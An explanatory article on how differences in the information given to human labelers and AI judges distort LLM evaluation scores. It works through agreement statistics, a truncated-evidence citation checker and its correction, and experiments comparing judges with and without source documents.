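# When human labelers and AI judges see different information: how the mismatch distorts AI evaluation

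## What information mismatch is and how it changes an evaluation score

In AI evaluation, an information mismatch occurs when two graders, usually a person and an AI model, judge the same output using different material. If the person has read a whole source document and the model has received only its first page, they can reach opposite verdicts on an answer even if both grade competently. Someone who sees only the verdicts will be tempted to blame the system under test or the AI grader, though possibly neither is at fault.

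AI models now do much of this grading. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot invents facts needs verdicts on thousands of answers, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them. The company therefore asks a second language model, called the judge, for a verdict on each answer, and gives it instructions and perhaps some supporting text. A person who does the same work is called a labeler. Even when the judge does nearly all the grading, developers use labelers' verdicts as the standard for checking it.

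### How developers use a judge and check it

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, reviewed how researchers run evaluations with AI judges and found a fairly regular sequence. A team decides which outputs to evaluate and by what criteria, then picks a model, drafts a prompt and tries out variants. The final prompt usually contains an instruction, a criterion such as factual accuracy, and the output itself. It may also contain a reference answer, which the judge should treat as the standard of correctness. The judge then returns a score, a label, or a preference between two outputs. This routine doesn't determine whether the judge also receives the source document, the earlier conversation, or the record of what a system did before it answered. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision can give the judge different information from what the labelers have.

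*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to validate a judge. Several labelers rate each output in a sample, and the team merges their ratings into a single "gold label" for that output. The judge rates the same outputs, and the team computes how often its ratings match the gold labels. If they match often enough, the team uses the judge to grade outputs that no labeler will read.

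Teams normally publish a rate, such as the share of answers that contain an unsupported claim. Guerdan and colleagues define the error in that rate as the share of outputs the judge flags minus the share that labelers would flag. They measure it separately from agreement because the agreement figure does not measure the error's size or direction. Few teams correct for this error. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb fixes such as asking the judge several times.

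*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models respect the norms of research integrity, includes a typical validation of its AI judges. Three people labeled 1,000 model responses with the same rubric the judges used. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, matched the majority label on 90.8% of 997 valid cases. The labelers matched one another on 90.5% to 93.2%, which is usually taken to mean that the judge did about as well as another person would have.

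Graders who share a rubric can still apply it to different material. A validation with matched inputs avoids this by showing the labeler and the judge the same material. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a small validation of this kind. The judge sorted wrong answers by type of failure. One author sorted 50 of them using the same rubric and case material, without knowing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 39. In many papers, readers can't tell whether the inputs matched. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite an earlier survey which found that many papers do not describe their labeling process at all.

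### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic for comparing graders is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. It is high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Two graders who each pass 95% of outputs at random will agree on 90.5% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, removes the agreement that luck alone would produce:

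κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned verdicts at random while keeping the same overall proportions. For each verdict, the two graders' proportions are multiplied, and p_e is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Many papers still use Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline. Its expert labelers compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, and the average kappa between two experts was 0.801.

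Whether a judge passes can depend on the choice of statistic. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three standard collections of graded answers. On JudgeBench, one of these collections, GPT-5.4 agreed with the correct labels 81.2% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.606. (The paper's largest gaps between raw agreement and kappa, 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, overstate the effect of chance because the agreement figure there excludes items that labelers called ties.) In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written humanitarian situation reports, the project plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but did not specify the statistic. All four judges reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa.

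Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. Both statistics are calculated from the graders' verdicts alone, so they don't account for what each grader had read before giving a verdict. Harvey and colleagues make the broader point that agreement is at best a sign of reliability, since graders who share a mistaken assumption will agree on wrong verdicts.

### What can differ between graders

The most obvious difference is in the evidence each evaluator sees, either the source text behind an answer or the records of what a system did. Suppose an assistant summarizes a 30-page lease and reports that the tenant may keep a cat, which page 27 permits. The labeler has the whole lease, but the judge's prompt includes only the first ten pages, so the judge marks the claim as unsupported. The first case examined below involves a similar problem, with a citation checker that read only the first 1,500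 characters of each source. When a system takes actions as well as writing text, the missing evidence may be a log. For example, if an agent reports that it has refunded a customer, the labeler can open the payment tool's confirmation, while the judge has only the agent's closing message.

Graders can also see different context, meaning the user's situation and the earlier conversation. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation and, ten messages later, asks for a high-protein snack. The assistant suggests almonds. A judge that receives only the last question and the reply has no reason to mark this down, but a labeler who has read the whole conversation will fail it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example from content moderation: whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from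 the text alone. Context can also influence a labeler's choice but be missing from the data that developers use for training. This problem, called hidden context, has its own section.

Background knowledge is harder to track, because no prompt or form records it. For example, if an answer gives driving directions over a bridge, a labeler who lives nearby may know that the bridge closed last month, after the judge's training data ended. But if the answer is about an obscure enzyme, the judge's training data may well cover more than the same labeler knows.

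Finally, the graders may have different reference answers. Suppose a customer asks how long a warranty lasts. The judge's answer key, written in January, says two years. The labelers received a new key in June, after the manufacturer extended the warranty to three years. The labelers will mark a reply of "three years" correct and the judge will mark it wrong, although both followed their keys.

### Why skill does not make up for missing information

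A little notation shows what these cases have in common. Let x be the output, and let z be all the further facts that bear on whether x is right: the lease, the allergy, the state of the bridge. The right verdict is a function of both,

v = f(x, z).

The labeler and the judge both see x, but they see different parts of the facts z. If x is right in situation z and wrong in situation z′, but the part the judge sees is the same in both, then the judge gets the same input and will give the same verdict. A judge with some randomness will give each verdict with the same probability in both situations. Either way, the judge cannot always be right in both, however well it reasons.

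In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) define whether an output is acceptable relative to the material it had to respect. A reduced view of that material is adequate as long as it never makes two cases that deserve different verdicts look the same. Their example is a real answer from a public collection. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the matter. That reply would be correct if the passages were silent on cost, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Because the reply reads the same in either case, a judge that received it alone could not tell which case applied, and it found no error in any of three runs. The same judge flagged the reply when the passages were added.

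This follows from the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory that no operation on a signal can increase the information it carries about its origin. If a photograph of a car is so blurred that two different number plates would produce the same picture, sharpening it cannot establish which plate it was. Similarly, a better model, a longer chain of reasoning or a vote among several judges can make fuller use of the judge's input, but cannot restore what somebody left out of it. The inequality does not give the size of the loss in practice, and Kumar and colleagues say they do not estimate it. It also does not imply that a judge needs all the information, since page 27 would have been enough in the lease example.

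However, a language model judge also has knowledge from its training, which gives it a second source of information about z. For example, it can tell that an answer naming Lyon as the capital of France is wrong without seeing a document. This knowledge may be all the judge needs for stable, widely published facts, but it includes little about a private lease or last month's road closure. It can also be false, which is worse than having no information.

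Kumar and colleagues observed this on HaluEval, a collection of questions with correct and invented answers. Given the answer alone, their judge wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers. When they added the question, which contains no evidence about the answer, the figure rose to 54%. When they also added the supporting text, it fell to 15%. They suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer, which it then used as a reference. The prompts with and without the question also differed somewhat in wording, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

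### A worked example with 200 answers

Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions from a set of long documents. The full documents support 160 of the answers but not the other 40, so the true failure rate is 20%. Labelers read the full documents and judge all 200 answers correctly. The judge receives shortened documents. For 48 of the 160 supported answers, the shortened documents omit the supporting passage, so the judge calls those answers unsupported. It judges the other 152 answers correctly.

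| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers: supported | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Labelers: unsupported | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The judge flags 88 of the 200 answers as failures, a rate of 44%. Its error, as Guerdan and colleagues define it, is 24 percentage points, and more than half of the answers it flags are good. The judge and the human labelers agree on 112 + 40 = 152 answers, or 76%. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.56 + 0.20 × 0.44 = 0.536, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.48.

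Each of the 48 is a false failure, a correct output that a grader marks wrong because the grader lacks the information that shows it is right. A team that looks only at the 44% will conclude that its assistant is unreliable and may retrain it. If the team also looks at the kappa, it will conclude that the judge is only moderately reliable and look for a better one. Neither step would help, because the judge made no mistakes on the documents it received.

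The error also distorts comparisons between systems, because the good answers that the judge wrongly fails are those that draw on the later parts of documents. Of two assistants with the same true failure rate, the one that uses those parts more often will score worse. If the judge instead wrongly failed 30% of every system's good answers, the better system would still rank higher.

Suppose the team notices the disagreement and gives the labelers the same shortened documents the judge saw. The labelers are as careful as before, but they now call the 48 answers unsupported. Agreement rises to 100%, kappa rises to 1, and the difference between the judge's and the labelers' failure rates falls to zero. The reported failure rate is still 44%, although the true rate is 20%.

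This is false agreement, meaning agreement that arises because graders share a gap in their information or a faulty reference answer, or because one of them saw the other's verdict first. It is more dangerous than a false failure, which at least leaves a disagreement that someone may investigate. A sound validation therefore requires that both graders see the same material and that this material be enough to decide the question.

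The example assumes a judge that treats missing evidence as a failure. A judge that passes answers when evidence is missing would have correctly passed the 48 answers, but it would also pass answers that a missing passage contradicts, as happened with the second floor. The failure rate would then be too low. Knowing that a mismatch exists is therefore not enough to tell which way the score has moved.

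### Telling mismatch from noise, bias and different standards

Graders also disagree for other reasons, and each needs a different fix. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers, distinguish five causes of labeling problems: mistakes by the labeler, unclear instructions, differences in personal values, a labeler from the wrong population, and "impossibility", where the item doesn't contain enough information to settle the label. A 2023 scheme by Sandri and colleagues, summarized in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), also separates missing information from sloppiness, ambiguity and subjectivity. An information mismatch is similar to impossibility, except that one grader has enough information to decide and the other does not.

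Noise is variation in a grader's verdicts on identical material, caused by lapses of attention or randomness in a model's output. Repeating the task exposes it, but people rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported whether labelers agreed with their own earlier labels. Noise and ambiguity also tend to be concentrated in hard items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models with a held-out human labeler and found that most disagreements were over texts that had already divided two other people. With a mismatch, the labelers will often all agree while the judge consistently disagrees with them. The judge's consistency doesn't rule out a mismatch, since a judge that lacks page 27 will lack it on every run. Norman and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its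 own verdicts almost perfectly (0.992 on a scale where 1 is full consistency) while strongly favoring one of the two positions in which an answer could appear.

That last habit is a bias, a preference for some feature of the output that has no bearing on its quality. The best-known bias is toward length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 newspaper articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When every summary was held to a fixed length budget, the share fell to 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been fair, since a longer summary can include more information.

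Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, avoided that problem by padding answers to nearly three times their length, so that a tie was the right verdict. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models still favored the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Norman and colleagues used a single comparison prompt and unpadded answers, and found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. The size of the bias evidently depends on the judge and on how it is measured. Length bias is a separate problem from information mismatch, because it also appeared in the newspaper study, where the judges were given each article.

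A difference in standards is the hardest cause of disagreement to distinguish from an information mismatch by verdicts alone, because in both cases each grader can be consistent and sincere. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI judges graded 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. All 29 had the same question, grading regulation, model answer and candidate's answer. They converged on ten answers. The other five were responses to a question for which the regulation does not settle how to mark a correct conclusion that omits a decisive statute. On those five, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the stricter reading. No further document would have resolved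 the disagreement, because the examiners needed a rule for marking such answers.

An evaluator can separate a mismatch from noise, bias and differing standards by changing only the information and checking whether the verdict changes. The evaluator keeps the judge, rubric, prompt wording and output the same, adds the missing material, and counts how many more verdicts change than when the judge is rerun without it. In the 200-answer example, restoring the cut passages would turn 48 verdicts from unsupported to supported. Adding information would not change a preference for long answers, and the Thai examiners already had all the information. The same test works on human labelers, who can be given a document that only the judge had and asked to grade again.

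Extra text can affect a judge even when it is irrelevant, so a careful version of the test includes a control. When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge the source for a different item, of similar length, it flagged more of the text in error-free answers than it did with no source. A flipped verdict also doesn't show which verdict was right, because the added document may be out of date or the grader may have misread it. Deciding that requires adjudication, a further review of the disputed item, ideally by someone who does not know which grader gave which verdict.

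## A citation checker that read only the first 1,500 characters

A real study ran into much the same problem as the imaginary example above. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways for an AI model to answer questions about 24 research papers, on subjects including medical trials, copyright law and eelgrass. The first, a retrieval system, stored the papers as short passages, searched them once for each question, and gave the model the passages that matched best. For the second, a model compiled the papers in advance into a wiki of linked pages, and an agent browsed the wiki to answer each question. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers for both systems, to the same 13 questions.

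Cochran had registered the main hypotheses and tests in advance, and two AI judges scored whole answers for those tests. The citation check was a later, additional analysis of whether an answer's cited sources supported its claims.

### What the checker did and what it first found

Claude Opus 4.7 split each answer into single factual claims and listed the sources that the answer gave for each one. This produced 132 claims with citations from the retrieval system and 241 from the wiki, whose answers were nearly twice as long. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then received one claim at a time with the text of the passages it cited, and returned one of four verdicts:

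- supported, if the passages state or clearly imply every factual element of the claim
- partial, if they support some elements but others go beyond them
- contradicted, if they directly contradict the claim
- unsupported, if they do not address it at all

The prompt told GPT-5.4 to be strict about the boundary between the first two. A claim was partial if even one element went beyond the passages.

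In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, the checker found support for 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims, against 18.9% for retrieval, and the wiki led on all six types of question. It also had fewer unsupported claims, 6.2% against 34.1%. Cochran suggested that this was because a wiki page has already condensed a paper into statements, so it often contains the exact sentence that supports a claim, whereas a retrieved passage matches the question and may not match each claim in the answer. The paper recommended the wiki to readers who cared most about accurate citation, but warned that no person had checked the verdicts.

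### The cut and the rerun

The script that sent the evidence to GPT-5.4 kept only the first 1,500 characters of each passage, which the first version of the paper did not mention. Retrieved passages were about 2,500 characters long and wiki excerpts about 430, so the limit truncated the evidence for 128 of the 132 retrieval claims and none of the 241 wiki claims. As a result, GPT-5.4 graded the retrieval system on roughly the first three-fifths of its evidence and the wiki system on all of it.

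In September 2026 Cochran scored the same claims again, with the same prompt and model, but with whole passages.

| | Verdicts changed from first run | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, first run (cut passages) | – | 18.9% | 34.1% |
| Retrieval, rerun with cut passages | 19 of 132 | 22.7% | 36.4% |
| Retrieval, rerun with full passages | 57 of 132 | 53.8% | 12.1% |
| Wiki, first run (full passages) | – | 40.2% | 6.2% |
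| Wiki, rerun with full passages | 24 of 241 | 41.5% | 7.1% |

Retrieval had trailed the wiki by 21 percentage points on supported claims but now led by 12, and it led on five of the six types of question. The wiki still had fewer unsupported claims, but its advantage shrank from 28 points to 5.

Some verdicts would have changed on any rerun. The first run also recorded only the model's general name, so the two runs may have used different versions. The second row of the table controls for both problems. When Cochran reran the retrieval claims with the cut left in, the number of supported claims rose from 25 to 30. With full passages, it was 71. The wiki claims are another control, since their evidence did not change, and their supported rate moved by about one point.

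Cochran also tested a third system, which broke each question into two to five smaller ones and searched for each separately. It nearly matched the wiki at connecting findings across papers, but the checker found support for only 19.2% of its cited claims, about the same as for plain retrieval. In the first version, Cochran concluded that wider searching could not close the citation gap, so the wiki must have a separate advantage in how it stores evidence. But the 1,500-character limit had also affected 200 of the third system's 219 cited claims. When the checker read full passages, it found support for 32.4% of them, the lowest rate of the three systems.

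Cochran withdrew the theory and the recommendation. The registered results still hold because they did not depend on the citation checker. The AI judges scored the wiki much higher than plain retrieval at connecting findings across papers, but the wiki used about 21 times as many tokens per question.

The correction also removed an example that the first version had presented as a retrieval error. The answer gave a hazard ratio, a measure of relative risk, of 1.38, while the checker's output listed the value in the cited table as 1.37. The table has both values, one for a narrower definition of the medical outcome and one for a wider definition, and the answer had reported both correctly.

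One way to avoid lopsided evidence is to let the judge read the whole library for both systems. Wright (2026) did this in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, in a later comparison modeled on Cochran's. The library there was material from a university course and filled only 12 wiki pages. Reading the whole library is less useful for checking citations, because the library may support a claim even when the cited passage doesn't. A citation checker needs the full text of the cited passages.

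### The two labelers who exposed the cut

Cochran found the error by checking the verdicts against human labels. Two people who had no part in writing the paper independently labeled 100 of the 373 cited claims, 50 from each system. They didn't know the research question or that the claims came from two systems. They read the full passages and used the checker's own verdict definitions, including the instruction to be strict. Before the labeling began, Cochran decided that the checker would pass only if it agreed with the labelers on at least 70% of claims, with a kappa of at least 0.40, when every verdict was treated as either "supported" or not.

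The two labelers agreed with each other on 94 of the 100 claims (kappa 0.81). The checker's original verdicts matched one labeler's on 54 claims (kappa 0.23) and the other's on 50 (kappa 0.19). Most of the disagreement was over the retrieval system's answers, where the checker and the labelers agreed on 17 of 50 claims.

The most direct evidence of the problem is 14 claims that both labelers called supported and the checker called unsupported. All 14 came from the retrieval system and cited a passage longer than 1,500 characters. In 13 of them, some of the claim's key terms appear only after the first 1,500 characters. When GPT-5.4 had the full passages, it changed its verdict to supported for ten of the claims and partial for the other four.

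The check worked because the labelers had text that the checker lacked. If they had seen only the truncated passages, they would probably have called many of those 14 claims unsupported too, producing false agreement, as in the 200-answer example.

### Where "partial" support ends

Even with the full passages, the checker did not agree with either labeler often enough to pass. Its corrected verdicts matched the first labeler's on 69 claims (kappa 0.40), one claim short of the pass mark, and the second labeler's on 65 (kappa 0.33).

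Missing text cannot explain the remaining disagreements. In every one about whether a claim was supported, the labelers marked the claim as supported and the checker marked it "partial" or, in a few cases, "contradicted". The checker had also used "partial" much more often in the first run, with 40 such verdicts against the labelers' 10 and 3. The wiki claims are the best evidence that this is a separate problem, because the checker had the complete passages for those claims from the start. The labelers found 78% and 86% of the sampled wiki claims supported, while the checker's rate for all the wiki's cited claims was 41.5%.

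This is a difference in standards. The labelers and the checker had the same written rules but disagreed about how much a claim may add to its source before it stops being fully supported. Some cases are very close. In one wiki answer, "in 95%" had become "over 95%", and GPT-5.4 called that claim contradicted in the first run and supported in the rerun, on identical input.

Other developers treat partly supported claims differently. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial service that treats a claim as grounded only if the reference texts entail all of it, so a partly supported claim fails. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews against the manuscript, has a separate "partially supported" label for claims that hold only in a qualified or incomplete form. A very strict standard can stop being informative. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*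 (2026), RAGAS, a widely used faithfulness metric, gave less than full marks to all 20 hand-labeled answers in a test, including five that the author had judged clean. RAGAS counts as unsupported anything the supplied text does not state, even arithmetic on figures in that text.

In Cochran's study, which system comes out ahead depends on whether partial support counts. In the corrected results, about 31% of retrieval's cited claims and 51% of the wiki's are only partly supported. Retrieval leads by 53.8% to 41.5% if only full support counts, but the wiki leads by 92.5% to 84.8% if partial support counts too. So the correction removed the evidence for the wiki's advantage but didn't establish that retrieval cites better.

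The labelers' own verdicts don't settle it either. The first labeler found 78% of the sampled claims supported for both systems, and the second found 78% for retrieval and 86% for the wiki. Both found that 16% of retrieval's claims were unsupported, compared with 6% of the wiki's according to the first labeler and 10% according to the second. Neither difference is statistically significant by a conventional test. The test that Cochran had fixed beforehand gives p = 0.049 on the first labeler's verdicts and 0.28 on the second's, but its formula supports conclusions about these 373 claims more than about the two systems. Both tests also overstate their precision because they treat claims from the same answer as independent.

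The labelers disagreed on six claims, and nobody adjudicated them, although the plan called for it. On each of the six, the corrected checker agreed with one of the labelers, so it would match the final labels on anywhere from 64 to 70 claims, depending on how an adjudicator ruled. Matching 70 would meet the agreement half of the pass mark. The first-run checker would fail under any ruling.

The evidence about the effect of the cut is much stronger than the evidence about how the two systems compare. The rerun isolates the effect of the missing text, and the labelers' verdicts on the 14 claims support the same conclusion. The comparison of retrieval with the wiki is based on 13 questions, one small library and one answering model, and the citation analysis was not part of the registered plan. The blinding of the labelers was also imperfect, since passage length alone identifies the system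 for 97% of the sampled items.

A second truncation remains in the data. Claude Opus 4.7 saw only the first 600 characters of each source when it split the answers into claims. It took the citations from the answers, which may have limited the harm, but Cochran did not rerun that step and the labelers did not check it.

Neither GPT-5.4 nor the labelers compared the claims with the original papers. The wiki's answers often cited wiki pages, which are AI-written condensations of papers. If the model misreported a finding when it compiled a page, an answer that repeated the mistake would still match its citation, and both GPT-5.4 and the labelers could have called the claim supported.

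## The same judge with and without the source document

Kumar and colleagues withheld text on purpose, whereas Cochran found the missing text only after publishing. They gave one judge the same outputs twice. The blind judge received only the output, and the informed judge also received the material the output had to respect. The model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

The outputs and verdicts came from seven public collections, and no new labels were collected. In four collections, people who had the source labeled the outputs. The other three rely on an answer key, a checking program or deliberately invented wrong answers. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each item three times. Some tests added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The most expensive of the three judges costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest.

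### What the source adds

The cleanest comparison uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues drew 1,100 of these claims, 100 from each of its 11 parts. They scored three judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document also cut false alarms, supported claims that a judge wrongly flags, from 43% to 15%. Switching to a better judge changed the score without the document by at most 0.022, while adding the document raised it by about 0.2.

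RAGTruth, the collection that includes the answer about adding a second floor to a house, gave a similar result. Its labelers had the passages and had marked that careful-sounding answer as contradicting them. Judges had to quote the erroneous text in 300 RAGTruth answers. Their score was F1, which combines the share of marked errors that a judge finds with the share of its flagged text that is wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest judge, scored 0.217 when blind, lower than the 0.336 that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored with the passages, though neither score is high. In answers that had no errors, judges with the passages flagged 25% to 57% of the text, and blind judges flagged 73% to 80%. The scoring inflates these shares somewhat, because it counts a complaint if the judge made it in any of its three readings.

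On news summaries from a collection called FRANK, giving the judge the source article reduced false alarms but did not help it catch more errors. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. A team using the judge without the article would have greatly overestimated how often its system invents facts.

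Giving the judge the source did not always help much. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use so much text. On translations from English into German and Russian, adding the English sentence lowered the share of errors found by 7 and 11 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the English sentence drew the judge's attention to meaning and away from the language of the translation.

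Some of the reported gains also depend on how a judge's free-text complaints are matched to the errors that labelers marked. On a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, a small language model did the matching, and the share of errors it counted as found rose from 65% without the passages to 91% with them. A stricter rule, which credited any complaint that quoted the marked text, gave 95% without the passages and 92% with them. The judge without the passages quoted so much of each answer that it usually covered the error, whether or not it had identified what was wrong. A second model repeated the lenient matching and agreed with most of the decisions, but no person checked them. The LLM-AggreFact scores and the F1 comparison are better evidence because they do not involve this matching.

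Before the runs, Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 predictions with numerical pass marks in a private repository. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met their pass marks, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The broad contrasts between blind and informed judges mostly held, but every attempt to use information theory to predict which individual items would benefit most from the source failed. The results therefore support the practical claim that judges need the source, but lend little support to a theory of how much they need it.

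### Which material helps, and how much of it

Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 166 RAGTruth answers, giving it only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the test narrowly missed its pass mark. When the researchers instead removed only those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. As with Cochran's citation checker, it mattered which sentences were missing. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88, and the judge found almost as many errors.

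Irrelevant text did little harm as long as the right text was also there. Adding ten unrelated documents to the true source lowered the share of errors found from 92% to 87%. Another item's source in place of the true one, the control mentioned earlier, did much more harm: the judge made 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, against 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. It also found more errors than the blind judge, but only because it flagged more of everything. (All of these figures use the lenient matching.)

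A correct reference answer seems safer to add, and many teams already have one for each test item. FRANK includes a human-written summary of every article, so Kumar and colleagues could test this.

| Material the judge had besides the summary | Erroneous sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
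| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary alone did not help the judge, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. This is probably because two good summaries of an article can include different facts. If a sentence reports something that the reference leaves out, a judge that relies on the reference will find no support for it. With both texts, the judge behaved much as it did with the reference alone. The researchers conjecture that it did so because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article. The result held when they reran the conditions that included the reference, but it comes from one collection and one judge.

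A reference answer helped when a question had one right answer. On HaluEval's question-answering items, the judge scored 0.645 without the supporting text or a reference answer, 0.852 with the supporting text, and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Part of that advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer largely repeats the reference.

A reference can also make a judge too lenient. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade the tool calls of AI agents, includes 1,322 cases in which a judge with the correct sequence of calls in its prompt scored a flawed sequence higher than a checking program did. Without the correct sequence, the same judge's score was close to the program's or lower. In the published examples, the judge called the flawed sequence logical when it had the reference and identified the flaw when it didn't.

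The instructions that accompany a reference also matter. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that just adding a reference to the prompt brought modest gains on open-ended tasks. Telling the judge to choose whichever of two answers was closer to the reference in content and quality clearly improved on this. These findings don't contradict the FRANK result, because a judge comparing two answers can use a reference as an example of good work without treating every fact outside it as an error.

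### When a system acts on a blind judge's advice

Developers often send a judge's complaints back to the system for it to revise its output, but a wrong complaint can make a good output worse. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of the 1,664 requirements. Each model then revised its responses once, and the program checked them again.

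After revisions based on the blind judge's complaints, the responses met only 70% of the requirements. The revisions fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the responses had already met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. When the researchers sent no complaints and only told the models to revise, the responses met 87%. With the informed judge's complaints they met 88%, and with an exact list of failures from the checking program they met 90%. On a subset of 300 responses, repeated rounds of the blind judge's advice lowered the rate from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

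In this test the blind judge saw neither the user's request nor the requirements, which is more extreme than most real deployments. In a later test it saw the request with the requirements removed, as if a developer had put them in hidden instructions. The rate still fell by 8 percentage points.

The harm from blind advice is less clear on the other two tasks. On HaluEval questions, where the judge saw the question but not the supporting text, the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. It also fell to 74% when the model was only told to revise, so most of the loss may have come from the revision itself. On school arithmetic problems, blind advice lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 85%, but a bare instruction to revise lowered it to 69%. With nothing further to consult, the model changed many answers that were already right. Blind advice from a second judge, Claude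 Haiku 4.5, also left the system below its starting point on all three tasks. However, instruction following is the only task with good evidence that a blind judge's advice was worse than no advice.

Access to the source doesn't make a judge's complaints accurate enough to act on. The informed judge only narrowly beat a bare instruction to revise, and with the informed Gemini judge, the arithmetic solutions still ended slightly worse than they began, at 86%.

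### Verdicts that do not depend on the evidence

A judge that sees none of the labelers' evidence can still reach their verdict on public claims by relying on what it learned in training.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested this with 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. They replaced the evidence attached to each claim with passages on related topics that people had written for other claims. The judge could answer that it had too little information, which was normally the right response here. A 9-billion-parameter model still ruled on 43 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family ruled on 21.

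Of those verdicts, 27 (63%) and 17 (81%) matched the reference label. Giving the same verdict on every claim in the sample would match the label at most 35% of the time. The models may have remembered the facts, or a substituted passage may have happened to bear on the claim, so Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat these verdicts as a clean error rate.

Some verdicts were plainly unfounded. The researchers also tested a procedure in which several models propose quotations for or against a claim and another model audits them. One version ruled that the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" was refuted, based on a real but unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365. Both single judges declined to rule on that claim. With the proper evidence restored, the larger judge was right on 156 claims and the smaller judge on 186, mainly because the larger one declined to decide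 so often.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, removed evidence more selectively. They asked a model for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. On claims about Wikipedia articles, four ordinary models kept between 25% and 56% of their original accuracy after the first deletion. These figures overstate the models' reliance on memory, because an article may support a claim in more than one place. But after four rounds of deletion, Llama 3.1 8B kept 32%.

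Ordinary training on claims and their evidence made the problem worse. A version of Llama that Deng and colleagues trained this way kept 89% of its accuracy after the first deletion. When they trained it on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without, the figure fell below 1%. The models are small or fairly old, so the percentages may not apply to current judges, but a judge trained only on claims with evidence probably still won't learn to abstain when the evidence is missing.

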